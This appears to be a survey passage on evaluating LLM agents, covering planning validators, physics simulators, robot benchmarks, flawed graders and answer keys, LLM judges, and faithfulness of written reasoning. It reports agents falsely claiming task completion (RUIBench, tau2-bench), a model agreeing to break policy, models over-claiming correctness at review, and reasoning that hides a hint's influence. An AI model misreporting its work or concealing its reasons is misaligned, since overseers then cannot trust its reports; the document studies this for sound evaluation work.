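Here pre(a) is the set of the action's preconditions, del(a) is the set of facts it makes false, and add(a) is the set of facts it makes true. The symbol ⊆ means that every precondition is among the current facts. The program VAL applies these rules to each step and checks whether the final state meets the goal. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) describes how VAL also reports the first step that fails and the preconditions it lacked. A tester can measure how much of a plan is executable without labelling any steps by hand, and any valid plan passes.

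Early results were poor. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) included 600 Blocksworld problems, and GPT-4 solved 34.3% of them in results added later. The benchmark also gave models finished plans to verify. If a plan contained an impossible action, the model had to identify the first such action and one of its unmet preconditions. If the plan was executable but missed the goal, the model had to name an unmet goal condition. GPT-4 answered 58.6% of these verification problems correctly, and the older InstructGPT-3 answered 12%.

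Models have since improved a lot. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on part of PlanBench without help from a planning program, according to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025). For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 much harder tasks. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. They also replaced all the names with random strings to test how much the models relied on the meanings of words. They checked every plan with VAL.

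| System | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

A plan counts as solved only if every step is possible and the plan reaches the goal, so these figures don't show where the failed plans went wrong. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses ACPBench-Hard, which tests the component skills separately. The benchmark has 130 items for each of eight tasks, including identifying which actions are possible in a given state, working out what state an action leads to, and judging whether a plan is valid.

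These benchmarks state every precondition in the prompt, so high scores show that models can follow explicit rules over many steps, but not that they notice unstated ones. GPT-5.4, for example, chose correctly in only 47% of attempts on the CORE-100 questions where an object has to be at the destination.

The tasks that Corrêa and colleagues used also involve no numerical limits. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* includes a task with such limits, in which the model distributes internet traffic among servers of limited capacity. A tester could describe the lift in the same way, with the precondition that the load never exceeds 500 kg. But somebody has to write that precondition, because the validator will approve the 530 kg load if the formal description leaves out the limit.

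## Testing physical reasoning with simulators, altered laws and robots

The lift plan problem in the previous section gave the model every number it needed. People who move real equipment often have to find a scale, weigh the crate, and change the plan if the crate is heavier than they expected. In an interactive test, the model likewise has to choose what to measure, act, observe the result and revise, and it can fail at any of these steps even if it would solve the written problem.

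### The loop and what a checker can score

In each round, the model sends a command, such as pushing a block with a given force. A simulator, a program that calculates how objects move, computes the result and returns what the test lets the model observe. The model then sends another command or submits an answer.

The simulator tracks the full state throughout a run, so a checker can score most of this loop. It can test whether a command was valid, whether the model took a measurement under the right conditions, whether a number the model cites appears in the log, and whether the final state meets the goal. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a simulated laboratory where a robot arm carries out 35 experiments such as titrations, combines several of these tests. A run succeeds only if the result is accurate, every reading the agent cites came from an instrument during that run,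 and the agent has put unused parts back. The checker also records how far each failed run got, such as whether the agent took a first valid reading or collected enough of them. Any valid method has to pass these milestones, so they don't penalise unusual methods, as milestones taken from a reference solution can.

Scoring a model's choice of experiments is harder, because many different experiments can work. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) has two modes in which models try to infer a hidden force law, but they choose their own experiments in only one. The difference in scores between the modes measures the effect of those choices.

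### Experiments in PhysMent

*PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tests seven models on 105 classical mechanics problems, each with its own scene in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The model has 26 tools, which let it apply forces, move or create objects, advance time, read positions and velocities, reveal hidden objects and submit its answer. In one scene, it has to find out which sphere is hollow by watching how the spheres roll. In others, it chooses each action based on the last result. For example, it can find the angle at which a block starts to slide by tilting the ramp, checking whether the block moves, and narrowing the range.

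The model has a limit of 5, 10, 15 or 20 rounds and can answer only once. A numerical answer counts as correct if it is within about 5% of the stored answer. The table also shows groundedness, averaged over the four round limits. Groundedness is the share of numerical statements in the model's reasoning that match a value from an earlier tool call.

| Model | Accuracy, 5 rounds | Accuracy, 20 rounds | Groundedness |
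|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.5% | 66.7% | 0.60 |
| Kimi K-2.5 | 27.4% | 56.2% | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 42.3% | 53.3% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.4% | 50.5% | 0.73 |
| GLM-5 | 46.7% | 48.6% | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5% | 40.5% | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.7% | 27.6% | 0.71 |

GPT-5.5 ranked first when the limit was 5 rounds, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first when it was 20, so testing with only one limit would have given a misleading ranking. Groundedness predicted accuracy poorly. Qwen 3.5 based most of its numbers on measurements but had the lowest accuracy.

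Chan and colleagues describe six recurring failures but don't count how often each occurs. One is answering too early. DeepSeek R1 had to find a coefficient of friction by experiment, but calculated it from the block's coordinates and answered after two of its five rounds. Another is running the simulation too briefly. Qwen 3.5 had to find the period of a 2-metre pendulum, but simulated only 0.1 seconds, found no movement and used the textbook formula. The other four are confusing one object's label with another's, answering in the wrong format, using the wrong value in a formula, and relying on a faulty simulation over theory.

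The model's answer for the pendulum, 2.843 seconds, is close enough to the stored 2.837 to pass, although the model never observed the pendulum's motion. PhysMent is designed to hide the quantities a model needs, but this prompt gives the length, and the formula requires only length and gravity. A tester can find scenes that are solvable without observation by asking every question once with the tools switched off.

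Scenes like this one may also explain an odd result. Chan and colleagues conclude that models struggle more with long procedures than with difficult concepts, because the seven models did worst on problems that combine one concept with a long procedure, averaging 13%. But they averaged 48% on problems that need several concepts and an equally long procedure, a group that includes the pendulum. If long procedures were the main obstacle, the models should have done badly on both groups.

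Their combined score has a different problem, because 15% of it depends on answering early. Claude Opus 4.7 scores 60.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.4, but Gemini answered more problems correctly and would be ahead without the reward for speed. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this component can penalise a model for verifying its answer, and they also report it separately.

### Worlds with different laws

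A model trained on thousands of pendulum problems can answer another one from memory. A test can change the laws of physics so that the memorized answer is wrong. Suppose a steady push moves a block that starts at rest. Under the ordinary law, F = ma, pushing for twice as long moves the block four times as far. In a world where force determines speed instead of acceleration, F = mv, the block moves only twice as far. A model that answers "four times" for the second world has probably used the ordinary law from its training.

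In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three worlds. The first follows F = mv. The second follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier bodies fall faster and a cart stops once nobody pushes it. In the third, Decay World, every closed system loses 1% of its measurable state per second, such as the size of a swing, a temperature, a rate of spin or the radius of an orbit.

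The models didn't run experiments. They read 10 to 12 plainly worded observations, such as a spring whose swing shrinks from 10 cm to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds, and then went through four stages:

- **Induction:** propose rules that explain all the observations.
- **Formulation:** rewrite the rules so that someone else could apply them.
- **Prediction:** use the rules to predict what happens in new situations.
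- **Review:** identify any errors in the first three stages.

Each stage ran in a new session, where the model saw only its own earlier answers. Two language models judged the results, and a person settled their disagreements. Each model went through each world five times. The table shows how many runs passed each of the first three stages. The last column shows how often a model over-claimed at review, meaning that it reported no error in a run that contained one.

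| World | Induction | Formulation | Prediction | Over-claiming at review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 5 of 6 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 10 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 7 of 9 |
| Decay World | 7 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

The numerical predictions in Decay World give the clearest evidence of recall. All 60 had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size, and the errors show which piece of ordinary physics the model fell back on. Most often, it had assumed that energy was what decayed. For example, a 20 cm swing should shrink to 12.1 cm after 50 seconds. The energy of a swing is proportional to the square of its size, so a model that takes 1% per second off the energy gets 15.6 cm instead.

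The induction scores are harder to interpret because the instructions also ban words such as "mass" and "friction", even to say that they don't apply. In the F = mv world, Gemini failed induction four times, which Zhang attributes to the model reverting to F = ma. Yet three of those four runs passed the prediction stage, where predictions based on F = ma would have failed. Some of the induction failures may therefore be due to how the model worded its rules.

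At review, the models reported no error in 22 of the 30 runs that contained one. Gemini reported none in 12 of 14, Claude in 6 of 10 and GPT-5.5 in 4 of 6. Zhang doesn't report how often the models flagged errors in error-free runs, and the same omission weakened Li's test of whether models notice their errors.

Other researchers have models experiment under altered physical laws. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes NewtonBench, a set of 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics in which models investigate modified versions of known laws. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the models received no task and no hint that anything was unusual. They did not investigate anomalies and only partly identified the altered laws.

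### Robot tasks and false claims of completion

*RUIBench* adds cameras and robot arms. Its 30 tasks include solving the Tower of Hanoi, finding a counterfeit coin with a balance, and inserting a graphics card. The researchers tested two programming agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra. The agents receive camera images and depth measurements, but not the simulator's record of where everything is. The simulated world keeps moving while they process this input, and they have to decide when a task is done. A program then determines success from the recorded positions.

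Averaged over 13 control interfaces, Claude Code succeeded in 70.1% of simulated runs and Codex in 72.2%. The interface determines which commands the agent can give, such as moving the gripper in small fixed steps or calling a ready-made operation like "pick". The agent can send commands one at a time or combine them in a program. Claude Code's success rate ranged from 45.3% to 80.7% depending on the interface, a much larger difference than the 2.1 percentage points between the two agents' averages.

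The agents were poor at recognising failure. In the 390 runs analysed for each agent, Claude Code failed 117 times and ended 96 of those runs (82.1%) by declaring the task complete. Codex failed 110 times and made the same false claim in 78 (70.9%). As with the false successes of software agents, evidence of the failure was often available. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra, in a fresh session, only the instructions and the last images each agent had received. It recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. It also accepted at least 95% of the true claims, so it wasn't simply rejecting everything.

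These percentages cover 23 tasks. Most of the other tasks have outcomes that are hard to see in a final image. The result is most informative for Codex, because the same model recognised failures that it had missed while doing the task. Codex also had a simple way to improve, since it made 92.1% of its false claims without looking again.

The count makes some of the claims look more deceptive than they were. In one run, Codex wrote that "one blue domino fell during handling" but ended the task with the "done" command instead of "give up". A tester should record the message as well as the command, because a person reading that message would know to check the dominoes.

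The researchers also tried telling agents whether each grasp and placement had worked. Without this feedback, 14 of 16 failed runs (87.5%) ended in a claim of completion. With it, 13 of 16 did (81.2%), and when the system also retried failed actions automatically, 15 of 20 did (75.0%). The share fell, but the number of false claims hardly changed, and each condition had only 60 runs.

### Separating perception, control and reasoning

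An agent that fails to weigh a crate may have misread the scale, dropped the crate or chosen the wrong experiment. To find out which, a tester can take over one part of the work at a time. Gao and colleagues did this with five EmbodiedLab experiments, such as measuring the focal length of a lens. The last row of the table describes a test that uses 27 experiments and needs no laboratory.

| What the agent still has to do | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3 |
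|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Operate the equipment and read the instruments | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Choose the method and read the instruments | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Read the instruments | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Calculate the result from readings given as text | 96% | 96% | 100% |

Most failures came from operating the equipment. Giving the agents the method and formulas made no difference while they still had to handle the equipment, but that alone doesn't show that they can plan an experiment, because their runs may have ended before a better plan could help. The third row is better evidence that they can plan, because they did well with their own plans once a program carried out the physical operations. A tester should therefore remove whatever stops runs earliest before testing the other causes.

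Gao and colleagues also gave agents exact depth measurements and a program that plans collision-free movements. Success rates changed by at most 10 percentage points, which suggests that the main difficulty was gripping and placing objects, not judging distance or planning a path.

Comparisons like these need a baseline for luck, because some failed tasks would succeed on any second attempt. In *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 28% of 391 simulated robot tasks using only the robot's sensors. It solved 45% when it could also look up the exact state of every object, 53% when it could return to an earlier state and try again, and 68% with both. To measure luck, Wang and colleagues also ran the tasks again with neither aid. Of 91 failures at steps that need precision, the model solved 19% in this rerun, 21% with exact object states and 36% with retries.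 Of 97 failures at less precise steps, it solved 14% in the rerun and 34% with exact states. Better perception would therefore fix some of the failures at less precise steps but few of those at precise ones.

The software that connects a model to its tools also affects how many tasks it solves. On the exam's core set of 456 hard tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 34% in Codex but 22% in Claude Code. The software can also leave out information the model needs. In a navigation test with a real robot, the interface reported the movement the model had requested, not the one the robot had made. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) attributes this failure mainly to the interface, because the model had no direct way to learn that the robot was facing the wrong direction.

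A tester can measure whether a model notices and recovers from failures by running each task twice, once with a deliberate fault and once without. *SCOPER* (2026) uses such pairs. The fault-free run serves the same purpose as the feasible twin of a written plan.

### Simulator errors and real hardware

A simulator can also be wrong. In one PhysMent scene, Kimi K-2.5 pushed two blocks equally hard to see which would travel further. The low-friction block moved 0.1 metres and the high-friction block 4 metres. The model wrote that this made no physical sense, but it based its answer on the measurement and was marked wrong. Chan and colleagues traced the result to incorrectly set friction values. They describe the expected answers as verified by the physics engine, but the published scene file stores the expected answer as text, so an error in a scene can make the simulation contradict it.

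Gao and colleagues guard against this with a reference solution for each task. Each solution uses the same controls and instruments as the agents and can't see the hidden values, so its success shows that the experiment works. To avoid rewarding an agent for a glitch, RUIBench also fails any run in which an object moves impossibly fast or jumps without contact.

Even a carefully built simulation may not predict results on real hardware. RUIBench repeated five tasks on a real robot arm, in 650 runs. Claude Code's success rate fell from 80.0% on the simulated versions to 39.4% on the real arm, and Codex's fell from 75.4% to 56.9%. In simulation, Claude Code did 23 percentage points better when it gave commands as programs rather than one at a time. On the real arm, it did 6 points worse with programs, as grasps slipped and the two cameras' estimates of an object's position could differ by 1.5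 cm.

Simulator error isn't the only possible cause of the drop, because the real tasks used different objects, a person judged success, and the simulated figures came from one layout per task instead of five. Comparing interfaces within each setting is therefore safer than comparing success rates between simulated and real tasks.

Real tests also take much more human labour. An operator supervised and judged all 650 runs, and the time limits allowed up to about 165 hours of robot time, not counting resetting the objects. Model fees for a simulated run averaged $1.06 for Claude Code and $1.66 for Codex. A tester with limited access to a robot can run the controlled comparisons in simulation and use the hardware to check whether the same agent and interface still perform best.

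## Errors in graders, answer keys and simulated users

In the PhysMent scene with the wrong friction values, a model lost marks for relying on its own measurement. Written tests contain similar errors. A failure on a benchmark may mean that the model was wrong, but it may also mean that the question lacked a necessary fact, the stored answer was wrong, or the grader rejected a correct reply.

### An audit of six physics benchmarks

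Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists, most of them at Yale University, look for such errors in six benchmarks. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics draw on existing exercises and exams. HLE-Physics (the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark and CritPt consist of new questions by experts. The reviewers gave each failure one label:

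- **Benchmark error:** the question is ambiguous or incomplete, or the stored answer is wrong.
- **Grader error:** the question and stored answer are sound and the model's answer is correct, but the grader rejected it.
- **Model error:** the question and stored answer are sound, and the model's answer is wrong.

Reviewers examined the 250 questions from PHYBench, PRISM-Physics, UGPhysics and HLE-Physics on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. They attributed 143 of these failures to benchmark errors, 95 to grader errors and 12 to model errors. On the three sets of existing exercises, benchmark or grader errors accounted for 148 of the 152 failures.

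Most of the grader errors occurred on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, whose graders compare formulas by fixed rules. In one PHYBench question, three identical balls sit on a smooth surface with a rope around them and a fourth ball on top. Each ball weighs P, and the model has to find the tension T in the rope.

Model's answer: T = P / (3√6)

Stored answer: T = √6 P / 18

Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives √6 P / (3 × 6), which is the stored answer. Both are about 0.136P. But the grader, which scores an answer by its edit distance from the stored expression, gave the model's answer zero. A program that replaced P with a number and compared the results would have accepted it.

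One of the benchmark errors is in an HLE-Physics question about the angles between stars, which asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). The stored answer is −√2, and GPT-5.6-Sol answered 2 − √2. The stored answer is impossible because a cosine never exceeds 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. The reviewer traced the error to an arithmetic slip at the end of a correct derivation.

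The share of failures caused by the test is so high partly because the model is so good. Suppose a model answers a share a of sound questions correctly, and a share e of all questions are so flawed that every answer fails. Then:

Measured accuracy = a(1 − e)

Share of failures caused by the test = e / (1 − a(1 − e))

If 10% of a benchmark's questions are flawed, those questions cause 18% of the failures of a model that can answer half of the sound questions, but 85% of the failures of a model that can answer 98% of the sound questions. A benchmark that is adequate for weak models can therefore be misleading for strong ones.

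### What the corrected scores show

Ansari and colleagues repaired or dropped the flawed questions and tested the models again, using a language model as the judge. The table shows GPT-5.6-Sol's average accuracy. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows what its accuracy would be if every question missing from the corrected set counted as wrong.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after | Score after, missing questions failed |
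|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 78.5% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 70.0% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 75.5% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 45.2% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 67.5% |

The two scores aren't directly comparable because the question sets changed. On HLE-Physics, the whole rise depends on leaving out 86 questions, all of which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in the audit run. Leaving them out is right if the reviewers judged them correctly. But the reviewers didn't check the questions the model had passed for flaws, and a wrong answer could have matched an error in the answer key.

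Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 failures, and they usually agreed on whether the model was at fault. They chose different labels for 56 failures, but in 34 of those they disagreed only about whether the question or the grader was at fault. In the other 22, one reviewer blamed the model and the other didn't.

The rise on CritPt is more robust, since the score would have doubled even if the model had failed all 16 missing challenges. Fourteen of those were missing because Ansari and colleagues lacked reviewers with the right expertise. However, the grading and the test conditions also changed. The original score comes from a public leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, which runs models without agent software. In the new test, GPT-5.6-Sol could use tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools in the new test either, and its score rose from 17.7% to 54.6%, so tools can't explain the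 whole increase.

Repairing the CritPt questions made little difference to GPT-5.6-Sol's score. It scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed challenges in their original wording when it was graded against the reviewers' answers instead of the official ones. The official answers are private, so the reviewers couldn't say which were wrong.

Careful preparation evidently doesn't prevent such flaws. According to Epoch AI, experts spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each CritPt challenge, yet the audit found defects in 21 of 56. CritPt's developers have since released a revised version. The best score Artificial Analysis lists for the original version is only 35.7%, by Claude Fable 5.2.

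Grading errors can also change a ranking. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol originally came last of three models, 20 percentage points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. After the corrections, the two were within half a point of each other. Most of the original gap probably came from how the models wrote their formulas.

All of these results concern final answers. PRISM-Physics also has a process score, but Ansari and colleagues didn't use it. A model that reached the right formula through an invalid step would count as correct in this audit, so the results don't establish that the models' reasoning was sound.

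Other fields have the same problem. OpenAI searched SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, for flawed tasks after the pass rate of leading models had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### When a model corrects the answer key

A strong model can help to find errors in the answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from researchers in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them when it could search the web. It first appeared to have failed several more, but checking with the contributors revealed subtle errors in their solutions. Once they corrected these errors, GPT-6 Astra's answers to those problems were all correct.

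Chandra and colleagues also avoided the kind of grading error that affected the rope problem. They gave the model a numerical value for every physical quantity, including some that the solution didn't need, and asked for a number instead of a formula so that a program could check the answer without a judge. Even so, they discovered after the final runs that two problems didn't specify a convention, and they had to extend the key to accept more than one answer.

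Rechecking the answer key only where the model disagrees with it misses wrong answers in the key that the model happens to match. Corrections made this way can only raise the model's score, so a tester should also recheck some problems on which the model and the key agree.

### Two judges, one benchmark

Judges also make mistakes. Of the 15 steps that the EngTrace judge flagged in solutions with correct answers, only seven contained real errors. A tester can measure how much the choice of judge affects the scores by having two judges score the same material.

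Kruthof had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 grade the same 1,057 proposals from DriftBench, in which models revise a research proposal under pressure from the user. Both graders scored adherence to the brief on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Judge | Single turn | Under pressure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.77 | 3.45 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.24 | 2.90 | −0.34 |

GPT-5.4 gave scores that were 0.535 points lower on average than Claude Opus 4.6's, but both judges' scores showed that pressure reduced adherence by about a third of a point. Because the difference between the judges is larger than the effect of pressure, a tester who used GPT-5.4 for the single-turn proposals and Claude Opus 4.6 for the others would have seen pressure appear to improve adherence.

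Turning the scores into passes and failures made the difference between the judges much larger. Any score below 4 counts as a failure, and 84.5% of proposals written under pressure scored 3 or 4, so a slightly stricter judge fails many more of them. GPT-5.4's knows-but-violates rate is 7.9% when Claude Opus 4.6 is the judge and 42.1% when GPT-5.4 itself is the judge.

The judges also disagreed about which model was worst, with Claude Opus 4.6 ranking Llama 3.3 70B last and GPT-5.4 ranking Claude Sonnet 4.6 last. The gap between their scores was widest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 0.81 points. Claude Opus 4.6 may favour a model from its own developer, or GPT-5.4 may be too harsh on it. The two judges' scores can't show which explanation is right without an outside standard.

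### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

Human raters provided that standard, and they found many more problems than the judge did. Of 486 constraints that both assessed, the raters flagged 61 as stretched or violated and the judge flagged 26. The raters found 27 outright violations, and the judge found none. In a wider comparison of 109 proposals, the raters found a violation in 30, but the judge had given only five of those a low score (2 or less).

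The human raters also found that pressure had a larger effect. On 67 proposals, adherence fell by 1.11 points in their ratings and by 0.42 in the benchmark's published judge scores. The two judges had agreed closely on the size of the drop, but both may have underestimated it. The human sample was small, and Kruthof was one of the four raters, but the raters didn't know which model or condition each proposal came from.

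A high rate of agreement can also arise when one outcome is very common. Kruthof compared the judge's verdicts with those of programs that check some of the constraints, and they matched in 96.3% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ was only 0.16. Because both graders approved almost every constraint, they would have agreed about 95.6% of the time even if their verdicts had been unrelated.

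Kappa doesn't correct for errors that the graders share. Suppose 20 of 100 runs contain a violation, and two judges flag only the same four and miss the same 16. They agree on every run and their κ is 1, but each finds only 20% of the violations. Judges can easily share errors if they learned from similar data, or if the same feature of a transcript misleads them all. Only a comparison with the truth, or with careful human labels, reveals such errors.

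### Judges that miss false success

Advani tested whether judges could spot the false successes in tau2-bench. Five judges read the runs and reported whether each task was complete and how confident they were. Advani converted these replies into a suspicion score for each run and measured the judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half.

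For example, suppose two false successes score 0.6 and 0.3, and two true successes score 0.5 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a false success with a true one, and the false success has the higher score in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

The highest score for any combination of judge and prompt was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani hid the agent's closing message. If people had reviewed the 10% of runs that this judge rated most suspicious, they would have caught 13% of the false successes, hardly more than if they had picked runs at random. Giving judges the full task specification didn't help. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

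According to Advani, the judges fail because they take confident language as evidence of completion. Among failed runs, those that ended with a claim of success got suspicion scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower than those that ended with an admission of failure. Part of this gap is reasonable, because an admission of failure is good evidence of failure. Hiding the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.576 to 0.640 and lowered DeepSeek-R1's. It should have helped much more if the message were the main problem, so confident language probably misleads the judges but doesn't explain most of their failure.

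The form of the question may matter more. These judges gave one verdict per run, and checking claims one at a time worked much better for coding agents' reports.

A simple classifier that Advani trained on word frequencies reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. Reviewing the 10% of runs it scored as most suspicious would have caught 72% of the false successes, although half of those runs would have been false alarms. The classifier also depended on the vocabulary of its training data. Its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse.

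### Tasks that reward the wrong behaviour

Checkers also give wrong results when the task itself is faulty. Cao and colleagues reviewed successful tau-bench runs by hand and found several faults in the benchmark. One airline task shows three of them.

In one task, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a cheap ticket. The policy doesn't allow it, and the task's designers expected the agent to refuse, so the target state is an unchanged database. In one run, GPT-5 refused to cancel the ticket, change the flight or add insurance. It then offered to book a new flight for $186. The simulated user accepted but put the marker that ends the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 never got a turn to make the booking. The database stayed unchanged, and the run scored 1.

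If the conversation had continued, GPT-5 would have made a booking that the policy permits, and its score would have dropped to 0. The designers had overlooked this way of helping the customer. Their scoring rules also contradict each other. The written criteria require only that the agent leave the existing reservation unchanged, so they allow a new booking, but the database comparison fails any run that changes the database.

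The same accident can also raise the score of a model that behaves badly. In another run of this task, Mistral-Large-3 agreed to cancel the ticket, against the policy, and the customer told it to go ahead. The conversation ended before the model could cancel the ticket, and this run also scored 1.

Cao and colleagues describe such cases as few, but other auditors have found more faults. *SABER: Small Actions, Big Errors* (2025) identifies mistakes in tau-bench itself as well as in agents' actions. Some airline tasks contain contradictory booking policies, and some retail tasks tell the agent to charge "the credit card" of a customer who has several. The paper introduces a corrected version, tau-Bench Verified. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the benchmark's maintainers released their own corrected task sets in March 2026 as part of tau3-bench.

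Faults like these can also distort measurements of false success. If a benchmark fails an agent that did what it claimed to do, the run looks like a false success, and a judge that correctly approves it is marked wrong.

### How to validate a grader

A tester can find many of these errors before comparing any models. The first step is to have checkers do as much of the grading as possible, by asking for numbers, stating the units and conventions, and comparing final states. The tester should then test each checker on the same answer written in several forms. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00".

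Answer keys should be checked against an independent solution. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, Ansari and colleagues asked each reviewer to outline an approach before reading the reference solution, which makes the reviewer less likely to accept an error in it. When there are too many questions to solve again, statistics can help select which ones to check. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use patterns in models' responses to flag suspicious questions for experts to review. For instance, a question is worth rechecking if strong models miss it more often than weak ones.

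Testers should also run the whole scoring system on cases whose correct score is known. For the cancellation task, cases that should pass include a polite refusal and a refusal followed by a permitted new booking. Cases that should fail include an agent that cancels the ticket, one that promises to cancel it just before the conversation ends, and one that does nothing. If any of these gets the wrong score, the tester has found a fault without having to test a model. For a judge, the cases that should fail need to include a confident report of work that the agent never did.

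To test a judge on real traces, people should label a sample without seeing the judge's verdict, the model's name or the experimental condition. In four of the physics benchmarks, reviewers saw an AI's preliminary review before choosing a label, which may have swayed them. At least two people should label each trace, and a third should settle disagreements.

The sample that people check has to include runs that the judge passed. Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 runs and flags 100 for violations, and people confirm 90 of the flags. The judge looks 90% accurate. People then check a random 90 of the 900 runs that it passed and find violations in nine. At that rate, the judge missed about 90 runs with violations and caught only about half of the total. The true share of runs with violations is about 18%, not the 10% that the judge flagged.

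From such a sample, the tester can calculate the judge's hit rate h (here 90/180, or 50%) and its false-alarm rate f (10/820, or 1.2%), and use them to correct its results on further runs:

Estimated share with violations = (share flagged − f) / (h − f)

If the judge flags 15% of the runs in a new batch, the corrected estimate is about 28%. The correction works only if h and f stay the same. They may change if the new runs come from a model that writes more persuasively, so the tester should label a fresh sample for each model and condition in the comparison.

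## When the written reasoning is not the process that produced the answer

A model may reach its answer by a different process from the one it writes down, so even a perfect grader of written reasoning can't establish how the model reached that answer. Testers therefore need to distinguish three properties of reasoning text. The text is valid if each step follows from the question and the earlier steps, consistent if it supports the model's answer, and faithful if it reflects what caused the model to give that answer.

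Written reasoning can be faithful without being consistent. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes an arithmetic task in which the user suggested the answer 50. The model correctly worked out that 20 + 25 = 45, then wrote, "To align with your suggestion, the total is 50." The sum is valid but doesn't support the answer, so the text is inconsistent. It is probably still faithful, because it gives the user's suggestion as the reason for the answer.

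Suppose the user had suggested 45, and the model had adopted that number and written out the sum afterwards to justify it. The text would be valid and consistent but not faithful. Nobody could tell this from the transcript, so a tester would have to change the suggestion and see whether the answer changed with it.

### Adding a hint

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran such a test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice questions without help. It then answered them again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the answer as influenced and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint:

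Faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

The idea dates from 2023, when Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that biased prompts could change models' answers without being mentioned in their explanations. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied it to reasoning models and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young found a higher overall rate of 69.7%, with models ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit.

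Models acknowledged 79.4% of the influential hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. The second figure may be too low. When Young moved the wrong option to first place without adding any text, 186 answers switched to it, compared with 650 after the hint about an earlier answer. If any change to the prompt would have switched about as many answers, more than a quarter of the 650 switches would have happened without the hint, and in those cases the models had no influence to acknowledge. A control with an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint would help to settle this.

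The rate also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. For the professor hint, a keyword search backed by a panel of judges found acknowledgements in 97.3% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, found them in 53.9%. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young reports that Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by one method and seventh by the other. Much of the disagreement probably concerns reasoning that mentions the professor but argues for the hinted option on other grounds.

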